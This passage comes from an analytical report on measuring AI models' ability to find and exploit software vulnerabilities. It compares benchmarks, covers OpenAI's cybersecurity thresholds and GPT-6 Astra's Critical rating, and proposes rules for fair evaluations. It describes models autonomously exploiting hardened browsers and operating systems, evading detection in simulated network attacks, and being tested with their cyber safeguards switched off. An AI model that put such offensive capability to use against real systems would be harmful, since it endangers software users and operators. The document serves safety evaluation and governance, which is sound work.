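One of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, recognised 97.6 per cent of the functions as vulnerable when it saw them without any surrounding code. On AWS's Deception Benchmark, which also includes safe code that looks risky, the same model missed almost none of the vulnerable samples when asked directly, but it also flagged 92 per cent of the safe ones. Its high score on the vulnerable-only dataset may therefore be partly due to a tendency to label code as vulnerable. That tendency does not fully explain the score, because human reviewers judged that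 Haiku had correctly identified and explained the flaw in 93.6 per cent of the cases they checked.

Researchers have known about this problem for some time. PrimeVul, a dataset from 2024, already paired vulnerable functions with their patched versions.

AWS's benchmark also includes cases with identical code but different surroundings. For example, a network rule may block an attack that the code would otherwise allow. A model that reads only the code cannot tell the safe case from the vulnerable one.

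The wording of the question can change a model's results as much as the choice of model. AWS asked each model directly whether the code was vulnerable, then asked again and required proof of an exploit.

| Model | Question | Safe samples flagged | Vulnerable samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 81.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct | 84.2% | 1.1% |
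| Llama 3.3 70B | Proof of exploit | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct | 41.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% |

Demanding proof lowered every model's false-positive rate, but also its recall. Models are easiest to compare when their false-positive rates are the same. With the stricter question, GPT-5.4 and Llama have almost the same rate, so GPT-5.4, with a recall of 66 per cent against Llama's 56, can fairly be called better on these samples. Claude Opus 5 caught more vulnerabilities than either but also raised more false alarms, so which model is preferable depends on how much each kind of mistake matters.

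AWS's removal of easy samples may also have affected the ranking. If AWS identified those samples using some of the 12 models it later tested, the filtering removed those models' successes and kept their failures, which would make them look worse than models not used in the filtering.

Testing on live projects avoids the artificial balance of a benchmark, but somebody has to judge the resulting reports. Li and colleagues ran two general agents and several specialised tools on 24 current open-source projects or parts of them.

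| Tool | Wrong reports, C and C++ | Wrong reports, Java |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 2 of 22 (9%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 54 (74%) | 63 of 77 (82%) |
| Specialised AI tools | 81 to 96% | 96 to 100% |

Codex looks far more reliable here, but it also judged the reports. People checked 621 of its verdicts, including some on each tool, and agreed with 94 per cent. A large overall error is therefore unlikely, though Codex may still favour reports that resemble its own reasoning. On Java code whose flaws were already known, Claude Code found 127 of 155 and Codex found 99. Claude Code seems to report flaws more readily, so it finds more of the real ones but is less precise.

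### Conditions for a fair comparison

Semgrep compared models under different conditions in an August 2026 test. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Mythos ranked fifth of 17 for precision and 15th for recall, finding 20 of 144 known flaws. But Mythos ran inside Anthropic's own security product, which looked for every kind of vulnerability, while the other models had a prompt about the one kind in the test. Semgrep also judged Mythos's reports with a language model and the other models' reports with fixed matching rules.

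Semgrep disclosed all this, along with the fact that another model's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. The low rank may therefore belong to the harness, the instructions or the scoring. A fairer comparison would follow these rules:

- **Version.** Every model searches the same frozen snapshot. Semgrep credited two models with finding a way round a length check in the FreeBSD function, but the vulnerable code that clearbluejar reproduces has no such check. Either the models imagined one, as Gemma did in one of clearbluejar's runs, or Semgrep gave them a different version.
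- **Scope.** Each model receives the same amount of code, whether a function, a file or a whole project, and the tester states which.
- **Hints.** The prompts are identical and don't describe the flaw. Even general help matters: when Li and colleagues listed each project's own memory functions, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68 to 90 per cent, and Claude Code's from 80 to 96.
- **Harness and judge.** To compare models, the tester keeps both the same. To compare complete products, each can use its own harness, but the result then describes the product.
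- **Attempts.** Each model has the same number of runs, and the tester reports how often it succeeded. Semgrep limits its tests to one kind of flaw partly because, as it explains in Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive*, a bare model's results vary wildly between runs when it looks for everything.
- **Clean controls.** The test includes patched twins, to check whether a model understands the flaw, and ordinary safe code from the target, to estimate how many false alarms a real scan would raise. A judge also reads what the model reports about a patched twin, since the function may contain a second, real flaw.

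A stronger model can do better than a weaker one when both get equal attempts, but worse when both get equal budgets. Suppose the model of ability 1 costs a fifth as much per attempt as the model of ability 3. On a flaw of difficulty 2, one attempt by the stronger model succeeds 73 per cent of the time. For the same money, the weaker model can make five attempts, and at least one of them succeeds 79 per cent of the time. On a flaw of difficulty 6, the stronger model does better even on an equal budget, with a 4.7 per cent chance of success in one attempt against 3.3 per cent for the weaker model in five.

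This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so it overstates the cheap model's results if the model keeps making the same mistake. Five attempts also produce more false reports to check, and the budget should include that work. A tester can report both comparisons, since a buyer cares about results per dollar and a researcher may want to know which model is more capable.

### Scanning the same project in sequence

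When developers on a live project repair one scanner's findings before the next scanner starts, the later scanner faces fewer and harder flaws. Suppose a target has 60 flaws, 20 each at difficulties 0, 2 and 6, and developers repair everything the first model finds. The table gives average results for the models of ability 1 and 3.

| Order | First model finds | Second model finds |
|---|---|---|
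| Weaker, then stronger | 20 | 17 |
| Stronger, then weaker | 35 | 2 |

If the weaker model scans a target first, it finds more flaws than the stronger one, so comparing their counts ranks the models in the wrong order. Curl had already been scanned when Mythos scanned it in May 2026.

AISLE has used the order of scans as evidence in its favour. In June, Fort pointed out in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE had found three vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its work there, matching Anthropic's public total. In a later forum comment, Fort made the same argument using AISLE's six curl vulnerabilities.

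These findings are good evidence that Mythos's searches were incomplete. They don't show that AISLE's system is as good or better, because even a weaker scanner can find something that a stronger one missed, as it does twice in the example. To compare the two systems, somebody would also have to run Mythos, with similar effort, on code that AISLE had just searched.

Scanning the same code later can also be an advantage. The first scanner's published findings show where the code is weak, and AISLE's cheap scan found its confirmed FreeBSD bug in the same part of the kernel as the flaw Anthropic showcased. Developers may also have added new flaws since the first scan.

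Public credits are an unreliable substitute for a controlled test. In OpenSSL's April 2026 release, AISLE received credit for five vulnerabilities and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. But AISLE had been working on OpenSSL since 2025, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much effort the company had put into the same code. Fort acknowledges that either company may have findings that are not yet public.

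If flaws are repaired between scans, the scanner that goes first can find the easy ones and leave the next with a harder target. Testers can avoid this by giving every scanner the same unrepaired snapshot of the code. If they have to compare two scanners on live projects, they can have each go first on a random half of the projects, so that neither always gets the easy flaws.

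## Checking evidence against danger thresholds

AI developers also use vulnerability tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to build or release without extra protection. Some publish safety frameworks that tie particular safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's framework defines its cybersecurity levels partly by how well defended the model's targets are, so anyone checking a test result against those levels has to judge the target as well as the model.

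### What OpenAI's thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cybersecurity, and a model can reach each of them in two ways.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First way | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits in many hardened critical systems |
| Second way | Automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
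| Consequence | Safeguards before release | Safeguards during development too |

The first way to reach Critical also requires exploits "of all severity levels" and a model that works "without human intervention".

OpenAI never defines "hardened" in the framework or explains how a "reasonably hardened" target differs from a hardened one. Its later paraphrases make the distinction even less clear. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes High as including remote exploits that work against "well-defended systems", while *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Critical as the ability to attack "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". By these descriptions, High and Critical differ in the number of targets and the model's independence, but hardly in how strong the defences are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal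 requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the Critical wording. One of its examples is adaptation to "hardened security defenses", again without defining the term.

The other terms are also open to interpretation:

- **"Many"** has no number attached. It could mean five targets out of five or five out of 200.
- **"All severity levels"** would, read literally, exclude a model that could build only the most dangerous exploits. OpenAI presumably means that the model's ability must extend to the most severe flaws.
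- **"Without human intervention"** could rule out any help after the first instruction, or only expert guidance. OpenAI's paraphrase, "without a person guiding each step", is looser than the original.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the framework, described the High threshold as vague and the Critical threshold as sounding extremely high.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes how it prepared a target instead of summing up the target's difficulty in one adjective. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a test network modelled on a company's, whose builders had worked out the likely threats, reviewed the security design and planted no deliberate way in. Anthropic was similarly specific about its attempts to exploit Firefox bugs, reporting that the two successful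 attacks worked only without the browser's sandbox. Readers can compare descriptions like these with the systems they care about.

### Old flaws and contaminated scores

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

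The highest score in the evidence from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was on ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. It gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any attempt runs code of the model's choosing.

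A model can get a perfect score without succeeding on every attempt. If each attempt had a 56 per cent chance of success, the model would have an even chance of exploiting all 41 flaws at least once. The test supplies the flaws, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find them. It also covers only the engine, without the rest of Chrome's defences.

Astra may also have seen some of the answers. When a flaw becomes public, people publish analyses and sometimes exploits, which can end up in a model's training data. Testers call this contamination. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same engine and exploited that instead. This would be useful to an attacker targeting an unpatched machine, but it is better evidence of what Astra remembers than of what it could do with an unfamiliar flaw.

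OpenAI therefore assembled a newer set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside summary of the results, reports that Astra scored 39.0 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model rated High, scored 11.5 per cent.

Contamination may explain only part of the drop from 100 to 39 per cent, because the two scores seem to measure different things. OpenAI calls the newer result a rate of code execution, which suggests the share of attempts that succeeded, whereas the older test counts the best of five attempts. If 39 per cent of attempts succeeded and every flaw were equally hard, Astra would exploit about 92 per cent of the flaws at least once in five tries. But if it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, the best-of-five score would still be 39 per cent. The newer flaws may also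 be harder to exploit.

During the newer test, Astra found two V8 flaws unknown to the engine's maintainers and used them in an exploit. A model can't recall an exploit for an unpublished flaw, so these two flaws are better evidence of ability than the perfect score.

Other tests also reduce the role of memory. For Sandbox Bench, OpenAI set 22 challenges on software resembling components of its own systems, and all but one involved flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. Astra's results varied by target. It succeeded against four of five runtimes, which execute programs, but only five of 14 file parsers and one of three network proxies. SRE-Bench uses 19 privately written programs to test whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Within four attempts, Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the challenges and Sol 68.7 per cent.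 Attackers can use this skill, but it is different from breaking into a system.

A set of recent flaws stays out of training data only for a while. Once developers train models on data from the summer of 2026, they will need another set.

### The attacks on a browser and an operating system

The expert-led tests match the threshold's wording most closely. OpenAI gave Astra source code, working builds, ordinary research tools and web access, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software. Up to 64 copies of Astra could work at once. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research.

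Astra took 29 hours to get through a browser's defences, including its sandbox, and run commands on the computer. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. On the operating system, it needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

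Individual copies could have worked up to about 2,600 hours in total during the 41 hours spent on the browser. OpenAI does not give the cost, and it withholds the products' names because some systems may remain unpatched. It also does not state how many targets the experts tried, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the two successes.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. On FrontierCyber, its set of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on "fully hardened targets", and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

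These findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's own. The two teams may have defined "hardened" differently, or Irregular may have given the model less time or fewer copies. Irregular's tests also had no public internet access. Seven failures are weak evidence in any case, because a model with a 35 per cent chance of solving each challenge would fail all seven about one time in 20.

| Wording of the threshold | Evidence for it | What is missing |
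|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for unknown flaws | Attacks on the browser and operating system; two flaws in V8 | Little |
| "Many" | Those two products, plus some of Irregular's targets | The number of hardened targets tried |
| "Hardened" | The browser's official release and a hardened operating system | Product names and configurations; any success on Irregular's fully hardened targets |
| "Critical systems" | A widely used browser and operating system | Any reported attack on industrial equipment |
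| "All severity levels" | Several severe attacks | A breakdown by severity |
| "Without human intervention" | Experts offered no ideas | A run in which nobody had to point out the missing protections |

The request to adapt the browser attack was a small intervention that gave Astra no technical help, but it relied on a person noticing that the first success did not count. An attacker could notice the same thing when the exploit failed on an up-to-date browser, so the intervention matters little for judging danger, though the result does not meet the strictest reading of the threshold.

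The evidence is therefore strong that Astra could exploit some hardened systems with very little help, but much weaker that it could exploit "many". OpenAI's system card gives an indicative threshold, a score set as a warning level, for each biological test but for none of the cybersecurity tests. The decision rested on judgement, which OpenAI's framework allows.

AISI's network tests the second way of reaching Critical, which is attacking a hardened target when given a general goal. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is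 appropriate for measuring their capabilities but not for measuring what the public can make them do.

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which suggests a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on that network. The results don't measure how often it would succeed on other networks, because every attempt had the same target. They support OpenAI's designation, but AISI published them three months after the decision, so they were not part of the published case for it.

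### Acting before the evidence is complete

OpenAI tightened its controls before it had decided that Astra was Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitoring the rest for risky actions.

The case for acting early depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would do 20 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. Adding safeguards is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in 21, or about 5 per cent. The evidence on Astra puts the chance well above that, even though it leaves "many" unsettled.

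Tests may also understate what a model can do, because attackers may have more time, better tools or a cleverer way of directing the model than the testers did. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound.

Precautions require more computing and can hinder defenders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. With its normal safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4 per cent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which maintainers use to check reports, compared with 92 per cent for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra's Critical rating explains little of this restriction, because Sol, rated only High, completed just 5 per cent under its normal safeguards.

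A harder objection is that the label "cannot rule out" may apply to every strong model. If a developer always assumes that attackers could do better than its tests, no result will put a model safely below the threshold, and the label will stop distinguishing one model from another. Developers can limit this problem by stating beforehand what result would count as reassuring, such as a model repeatedly failing on named hardened targets even when given a large budget.

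The consequences of a Critical rating were also unsettled. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it could no longer rule out Critical capability, OpenAI was still promising a revision. By then it had adopted new controls and allowed some work on Astra to continue under them. That may have been reasonable, but a threshold is easier to enforce when the developer has decided in advance what to do when a model reaches it.

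### What attackers and defenders need to measure

A false report takes up maintainers' time, but an attacker with a copy of the software can check it with one more test on a private machine.

On the earlier target with five vulnerable functions, four of about 504 reports were true, a precision of 0.8 per cent. A maintainer who spent two hours on each report would need about 1,000 hours. An attacker who could test each candidate automatically for $5 would spend about $2,500.

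If the attacker's tests confirm 70 per cent of the real flaws, and one confirmed flaw in ten leads to a usable attack, the attacker has a 25 per cent chance of at least one success on this target. Trying 20 similar targets would cost about $50,000 and raise that chance to more than 99 per cent, with precision still at 0.8 per cent. A model whose reports would frustrate a maintainer can therefore be quite useful to a criminal who is willing to attack any of several targets.

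| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false report | Someone's time to read it | A private test |
| What counts as success | Repairing every flaw that an attacker could use | One working attack |
| Choice of target | Must protect the software in use | Can often pick the weakest |
| Most useful measures | Precision, recall, hours per repair | Chance of at least one success for a given budget |

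Recall matters more to defenders than to attackers because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. If software has ten usable flaws and a defender's search has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching each one, it will miss at least one 89 per cent of the time.

Test designers have to decide which of these positions they are measuring. ExploitGym, another of the benchmarks in OpenAI's assessment, gives credit only if the model exploits the flaw named in the task. This rule prevents models from earning credit through shortcuts, but a different flaw would serve a real attacker just as well. Astra's score of 42.4 per cent may therefore understate how often it could have broken in.

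The contrast between defenders and attackers has limits. Defenders who run their own searches can also test candidate findings privately before anyone reads them, as Mozilla does. Attackers can't rehearse everything, because a company's live network may differ from their copy and failed attempts may alert its staff. In Irregular's smaller exercises, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52 per cent of the time at avoiding detection. Success against 19 weaker targets also doesn't help an attacker who wants one particular target.

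Low precision and a low count of flaws found in one mature target are both poor evidence that a model is safe. The model that found so few flaws in curl, where few seemed to remain, also found hundreds in Firefox. Anyone who judged it by the curl scan alone would have badly underestimated its danger.

### Many flaws in neglected code

The opposite mistake is to treat finding many flaws in poorly maintained software as proof that a model can defeat hardened systems. By the earlier ability formula, a model can find nearly all the easy flaws and hardly any of the hardest. Finding a thousand more easy flaws would raise its count without showing whether it can find hard ones. Irregular's results follow the same pattern, with 86 successes overall and none on the seven hardest challenges.

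Finding a flaw is only part of breaking into a hardened system, which has defences that neglected software lacks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, could turn very few of the bugs it found in Firefox into working attacks.

Easy targets are more useful for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold. A model that fails on neglected code, despite a serious effort by testers, will probably fail on hardened code too. OpenAI similarly says in its governance framework that some evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model is above it.

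Success on neglected code can still be dangerous, because people rely on a great deal of software that nobody has hardened. The second condition of OpenAI's High threshold covers any "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" and does not require a hardened target. A model that finds and exploits hundreds of flaws in neglected but widely used programs could therefore reach High without coming near Critical.

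## Designing an evaluation that accounts for target difficulty

Many disputes over the Firefox, curl and Astra results concern details that nobody set or published beforehand, such as how many targets the testers tried, how much they spent and who judged the reports. Testers can settle these details in eight steps before a search begins.

| Step | What testers choose | Usual failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
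| 1. State the decision | What each possible result would lead to | Finding a use for the score afterwards | Standard in medicine; in draft guidance for AI |
| 2. Define the population | The software the conclusion should cover | Testing whatever is easy to set up | Standard in medicine; rare here |
| 3. Sort targets by difficulty | The evidence for each group | Moving a target after seeing the result | A few benchmarks do it |
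| 4. Include clean code | Patched twins and ordinary code | Counting every report on it as wrong | Several benchmarks do it |
| 5. Fix the effort | Budget, hints, tools and attempts | Giving one model more help | Common |
| 6. Choose judges | Who decides, and by what rule | Letting judges know whose report they are reading | Standard in medicine; uneven here |
| 7. Set stopping rules | When each run and the whole test end | Stopping at a convenient result | Common for runs; rare for whole tests |
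| 8. Report every candidate | A final status for each one | Publishing only the confirmed flaws | Proposal, with partial examples |

Publishing the weights behind an average and planning a check against later discoveries are also proposals, and nobody appears to have tested whether the whole procedure leads to better decisions.

Existing guidance covers only parts of how to design such an evaluation. NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a 2026 draft, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves tests of AI agents out of its best-practice document and refers readers to NIST and the evaluator METR. McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, covers only chemistry and biology.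 In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises combining several kinds of cyber test but says it is still unclear which combination is enough.

### The decision and the population

*NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the NIST draft, says that under the draft evaluators first define their objective and then choose benchmarks that meet it. A maintainer choosing a scanner needs to know its precision on one project and how many hours of triage it will create. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards needs to know how often the model succeeds against hardened targets on an attacker's budget. The developer might make clear in advance which result would matter by adopting a rule such as "add safeguards unless we can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate on hardened targets is below 5 per cent".

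The US government's voluntary hacking tests for new models have no public rule of this kind. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reports that the White House has not disclosed the thresholds or methods, and that it is unclear what would happen if a model did very well.

The population is all the software that the conclusion should cover. Testers can list this software, such as the 400 programs that a country's hospitals and power companies rely on most, and draw targets from the list at random. In practice, they tend to pick open-source programs that are easy to build and run. But much important software is available only as compiled code. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore tested seven models on 12 Windows kernel components without the source code.

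### Sorting targets by difficulty

Testers can sort targets into soft, medium and hardened groups using evidence collected before any model runs. Under one possible rule, a program would count as hardened if its developers have fuzzed it continuously for five years, outside experts have audited it in the past two years, and it has a sandbox or a similar defence. A medium program would meet one or two of these conditions, and a soft program none. Two people who have seen no results can apply the rule separately and record where they disagree.

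The closest existing example is Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which places challenges in Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands before any model attempts them. To choose a band, Irregular considers the programming language, past security scrutiny, the rate of vulnerabilities over time, the defences and the likely number of steps in an attack. After the runs, it compares the predicted difficulty with what the models achieved.

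That comparison is necessary because a target's history can be a poor guide to how a model will do. In the nine months after the Windows version that Kim and colleagues tested, Microsoft fixed 48 vulnerabilities in the component that handles the graphical interface and 13 in a file-system driver called ReFS. But the seven models reported only six flaws in the graphical component and 63 in ReFS, counting a flaw once for each model that found it.

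Testers should not move a target to another difficulty group because of its result. If they reclassify a program as not hardened whenever a model breaks it, no model can ever succeed on a hardened target. They can publish the results under the original grouping and add a second analysis with a revised grouping.

Groupings also go out of date. Flaws become public, new techniques spread and developers add defences, so a challenge can become easier or harder within months. Irregular therefore compares models only when they attempt the same snapshot at the same time.

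### Code without known flaws

To measure false alarms, a test needs both patched copies of the vulnerable code and ordinary code from the target. Some benchmarks include patched copies, such as *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), which covers errors in applications' business logic.

Code with no known flaw may still contain an unknown one, so a vulnerability reported in it is not automatically a false alarm. *SkillSecurer* (2026), a study of flaws in the instruction files that people give to AI agents, calls its clean set "likely-benign" for this reason. Three experts independently reviewed every finding the system made in that set, and the majority decided whether each one was a real vulnerability.

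### Planted flaws, past flaws and live code

Testers can plant flaws in a program, use an old version whose flaws people have since discovered, or search current code.

| | Planted flaws | Past flaws in a frozen snapshot | Live code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Known | Known for the flaws on the list | Unknown |
| Realism | Uncertain | Real mistakes, but only those somebody found | High |
| Risk that the model remembers the answer | Low if new and private | High for flaws disclosed before training ended | Low |
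| Can testers repeat it? | Yes | Yes | Only on a saved copy, and disclosed flaws become past flaws |
| Effect of earlier scans | None | None | Fewer and harder flaws remain |

Planting flaws lets evaluators calculate recall exactly, but the person or model that inserts them may choose places and mistakes that are unusually easy to spot. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI vulnerability research, treats results on planted flaws as benchmark evidence only, even when the flaws are planted in a real program.

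*PatchBench* (2026), a test of how well agents repair flaws, applies the patch for a past flaw in reverse to the newest version of the project where it still fits. This restores a real mistake in code that has since changed, though a model may still recognise the original.

The main weakness of testing a model on past flaws is that it may recognise them, which is difficult to rule out. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) points out that a solution may be in a model's training data even if nobody can find it in public. Kim and colleagues limited the problem by dating each fix. At most 27 of their 248 findings matched an update that was public before the model's training or release date. For the four models with published cutoff dates, the odds of finding a flaw fixed after the cutoff were 0.92 times the odds for one fixed before it (95 per cent interval 0.46 to 1.83). This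 result shows no sign of memorisation but does not rule out a moderate amount.

Another defence is to keep the answers secret. AWS publishes the samples in its Deception Benchmark without saying which are vulnerable, and mixes 5,127 unscored samples with 9,695 scored ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government programme that withholds its test data, though the programme is starting with models that interpret images.

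Testing a model on live code avoids the problem of memorized vulnerabilities, but evaluators can't measure recall because they don't know how many vulnerabilities the code contains. If the model finds none, it may be weak, or earlier scans may have left little to find.

An evaluation needs a combination of targets because results on one kind can differ greatly from results on another. Shakevsky and colleagues' system, using GPT-5.5, caught 64 of 66 known flaws (97 per cent). Kim and colleagues' seven models together found only 25 per cent of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft later fixed. The studies used different systems and programs, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of target type, but a tester who had seen only the first result could easily have expected too much of the second search.

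Li and colleagues tested the same tools on both past flaws and live code, and the size of Codex's lead changed completely.

| Share of C and C++ reports judged right | Programs with known flaws | Current programs |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 40% | 91% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 26% |

In the test on programs with known flaws, a report counted as correct only if it matched one of those flaws, so some genuine discoveries may have been marked wrong. In the test on current programs, Codex was both a competitor and the main judge. Codex came first in both tests, but its lead was 13 points in one and 65 in the other.

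An evaluation can combine planted flaws and clean code to measure recall and the false-alarm rate under controlled conditions, past flaws to compare models in a repeatable way, and live code to test whether either result holds in practice. If a system catches most planted flaws but few of the flaws that people later discover in similar programs, the planted ones were probably too easy.

### Effort, judges and stopping rules

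An evaluation's budget should match the decision it informs. A test of whether a model is dangerous should allow the money, time and tools a capable attacker might have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly given models better tools and obtained better results than the developers did in their own tests.

To measure how much tools matter, Kim and colleagues ran their strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, with different disassemblers, which are programs that turn compiled code into a readable form. The model found about a fifth more flaws with either of two alternatives than with the standard disassembler, and 67 per cent fewer with no disassembler. That drop is large enough to change a decision about whether a model is dangerous, so a report should list the tools as well as the budget.

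Judges should not know which model wrote a report or which difficulty group the target belongs to. Putting every report into the same format helps hide which model wrote it. At AWS, several reviewers examine each label without seeing one another's verdicts or the original reasoning. When they can't agree, AWS stops scoring the sample instead of correcting it. This keeps wrong labels out, but it may also remove the hardest cases to judge, which a maintainer would still have to deal with.

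A model can grade vulnerability reports if testers first check it on reports whose correct verdicts they know. Kim and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol as the judge, which was also one of the models they were testing. They gave it 30 real crashes with deliberately wrong explanations, and it rejected them all. It also accepted all 30 genuine reports in a separate set. When people reviewed its verdicts in the main test, they overturned one of 277 acceptances. This is good evidence that the judge was reliable, although the researchers wrote the wrong explanations themselves, and the models being tested may make subtler mistakes.

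A run can end at a fixed budget or when the model stops making new discoveries. The second rule would have led to a wrong judgment of GPT-6 Sol, even though it looks efficient. Kim and colleagues let each model write three million tokens (pieces of text) per target.

| New flaws found, all 12 targets | First million tokens per target | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |
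| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |

If the testers had stopped each model once its yield fell by half, they would have missed 43 of Sol's 116 flaws but only one of Grok's. Grok still submitted 12 reports in its last million tokens, so its extra budget mostly gave the judge more reports to check. Reporting results at several points within a fixed budget shows both patterns.

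### How many targets are enough

Suppose a model fails on all ten hardened targets in a test. If its true success rate is p and the targets are a random sample, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 26 per cent, so 26 per cent is the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. For any number of targets n with no success:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Hardened targets | Successes | Upper bound |
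|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 0 | Just under 5% |
| 59 | 1 | 7.8% |
| 93 | 1 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | 0 | Just under 1% |

A model that breaks one in four hardened targets could still fail on ten in a row. To show that the success rate is below 5 per cent, a tester needs 59 targets with no successes, or 93 with at most one.

The tester has to choose between those two plans beforehand. Someone who plans for 59, sees one success and then adds 34 more targets gives the model two chances to pass. A model with a true rate of exactly 5 per cent would then pass 7.5 per cent of the time, instead of at most 5 per cent.

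Repeated attempts on one target don't count as extra targets. If a model makes six attempts on each of ten programs and all 60 fail, the upper bound on the share of programs it can break is still 26 per cent. The same formula applies to judges. Kim and colleagues' judge correctly rejected 30 out of 30 reports, so the upper bound on the rate at which it would accept such reports is 9.5 per cent.

### Averages and the mix of targets

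An overall success rate depends on how many targets the tester includes at each difficulty level. Suppose Model A succeeds on 60 per cent of soft targets, 20 per cent of medium ones and 2 per cent of hardened ones, while Model B does worse on soft targets and better on the others. Either model could have the higher overall rate, depending on the mix of targets.

| | Soft | Medium | Hardened | Average, 70/20/10 mix | Average, 10/30/60 mix |
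|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 2% | 46% | 13% |
| Model B | 50% | 30% | 8% | 42% | 19% |

With mostly soft targets, Model A's average is 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 2, or 46 per cent, and it ranks first. With mostly hardened targets, its average drops to 13 per cent and Model B ranks first. If testers publish each group's rate and weight, readers can recalculate the average for the software they care about.

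The mix of targets also determines where extra tests are most useful. If all ten attempts on hardened targets fail, the true success rate on those targets could still be anywhere from zero to 26 per cent. That uncertainty could change the average success rate by less than three points if hardened targets make up a tenth of the mix, but by up to 16 points if they make up 60 per cent.

Kim and colleagues' results show the same effect in a real comparison. In three components that read disk images, GPT-6 Sol found 99 flaws and Claude Opus 5 found 39. In the other nine components, each model found 17, so a test without the disk-image components would have ended in a tie.

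Published claims often combine results from easier and harder targets without letting readers separate them. Lbath and colleagues reserve their highest grade for precision on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years, and they give it to Claude Mythos Preview. They cite the share of its severe findings that independent reviewers confirmed, but that share is pooled across many projects, so it doesn't show how precise the model was on the most thoroughly audited ones.

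### Estimating recall from later discoveries

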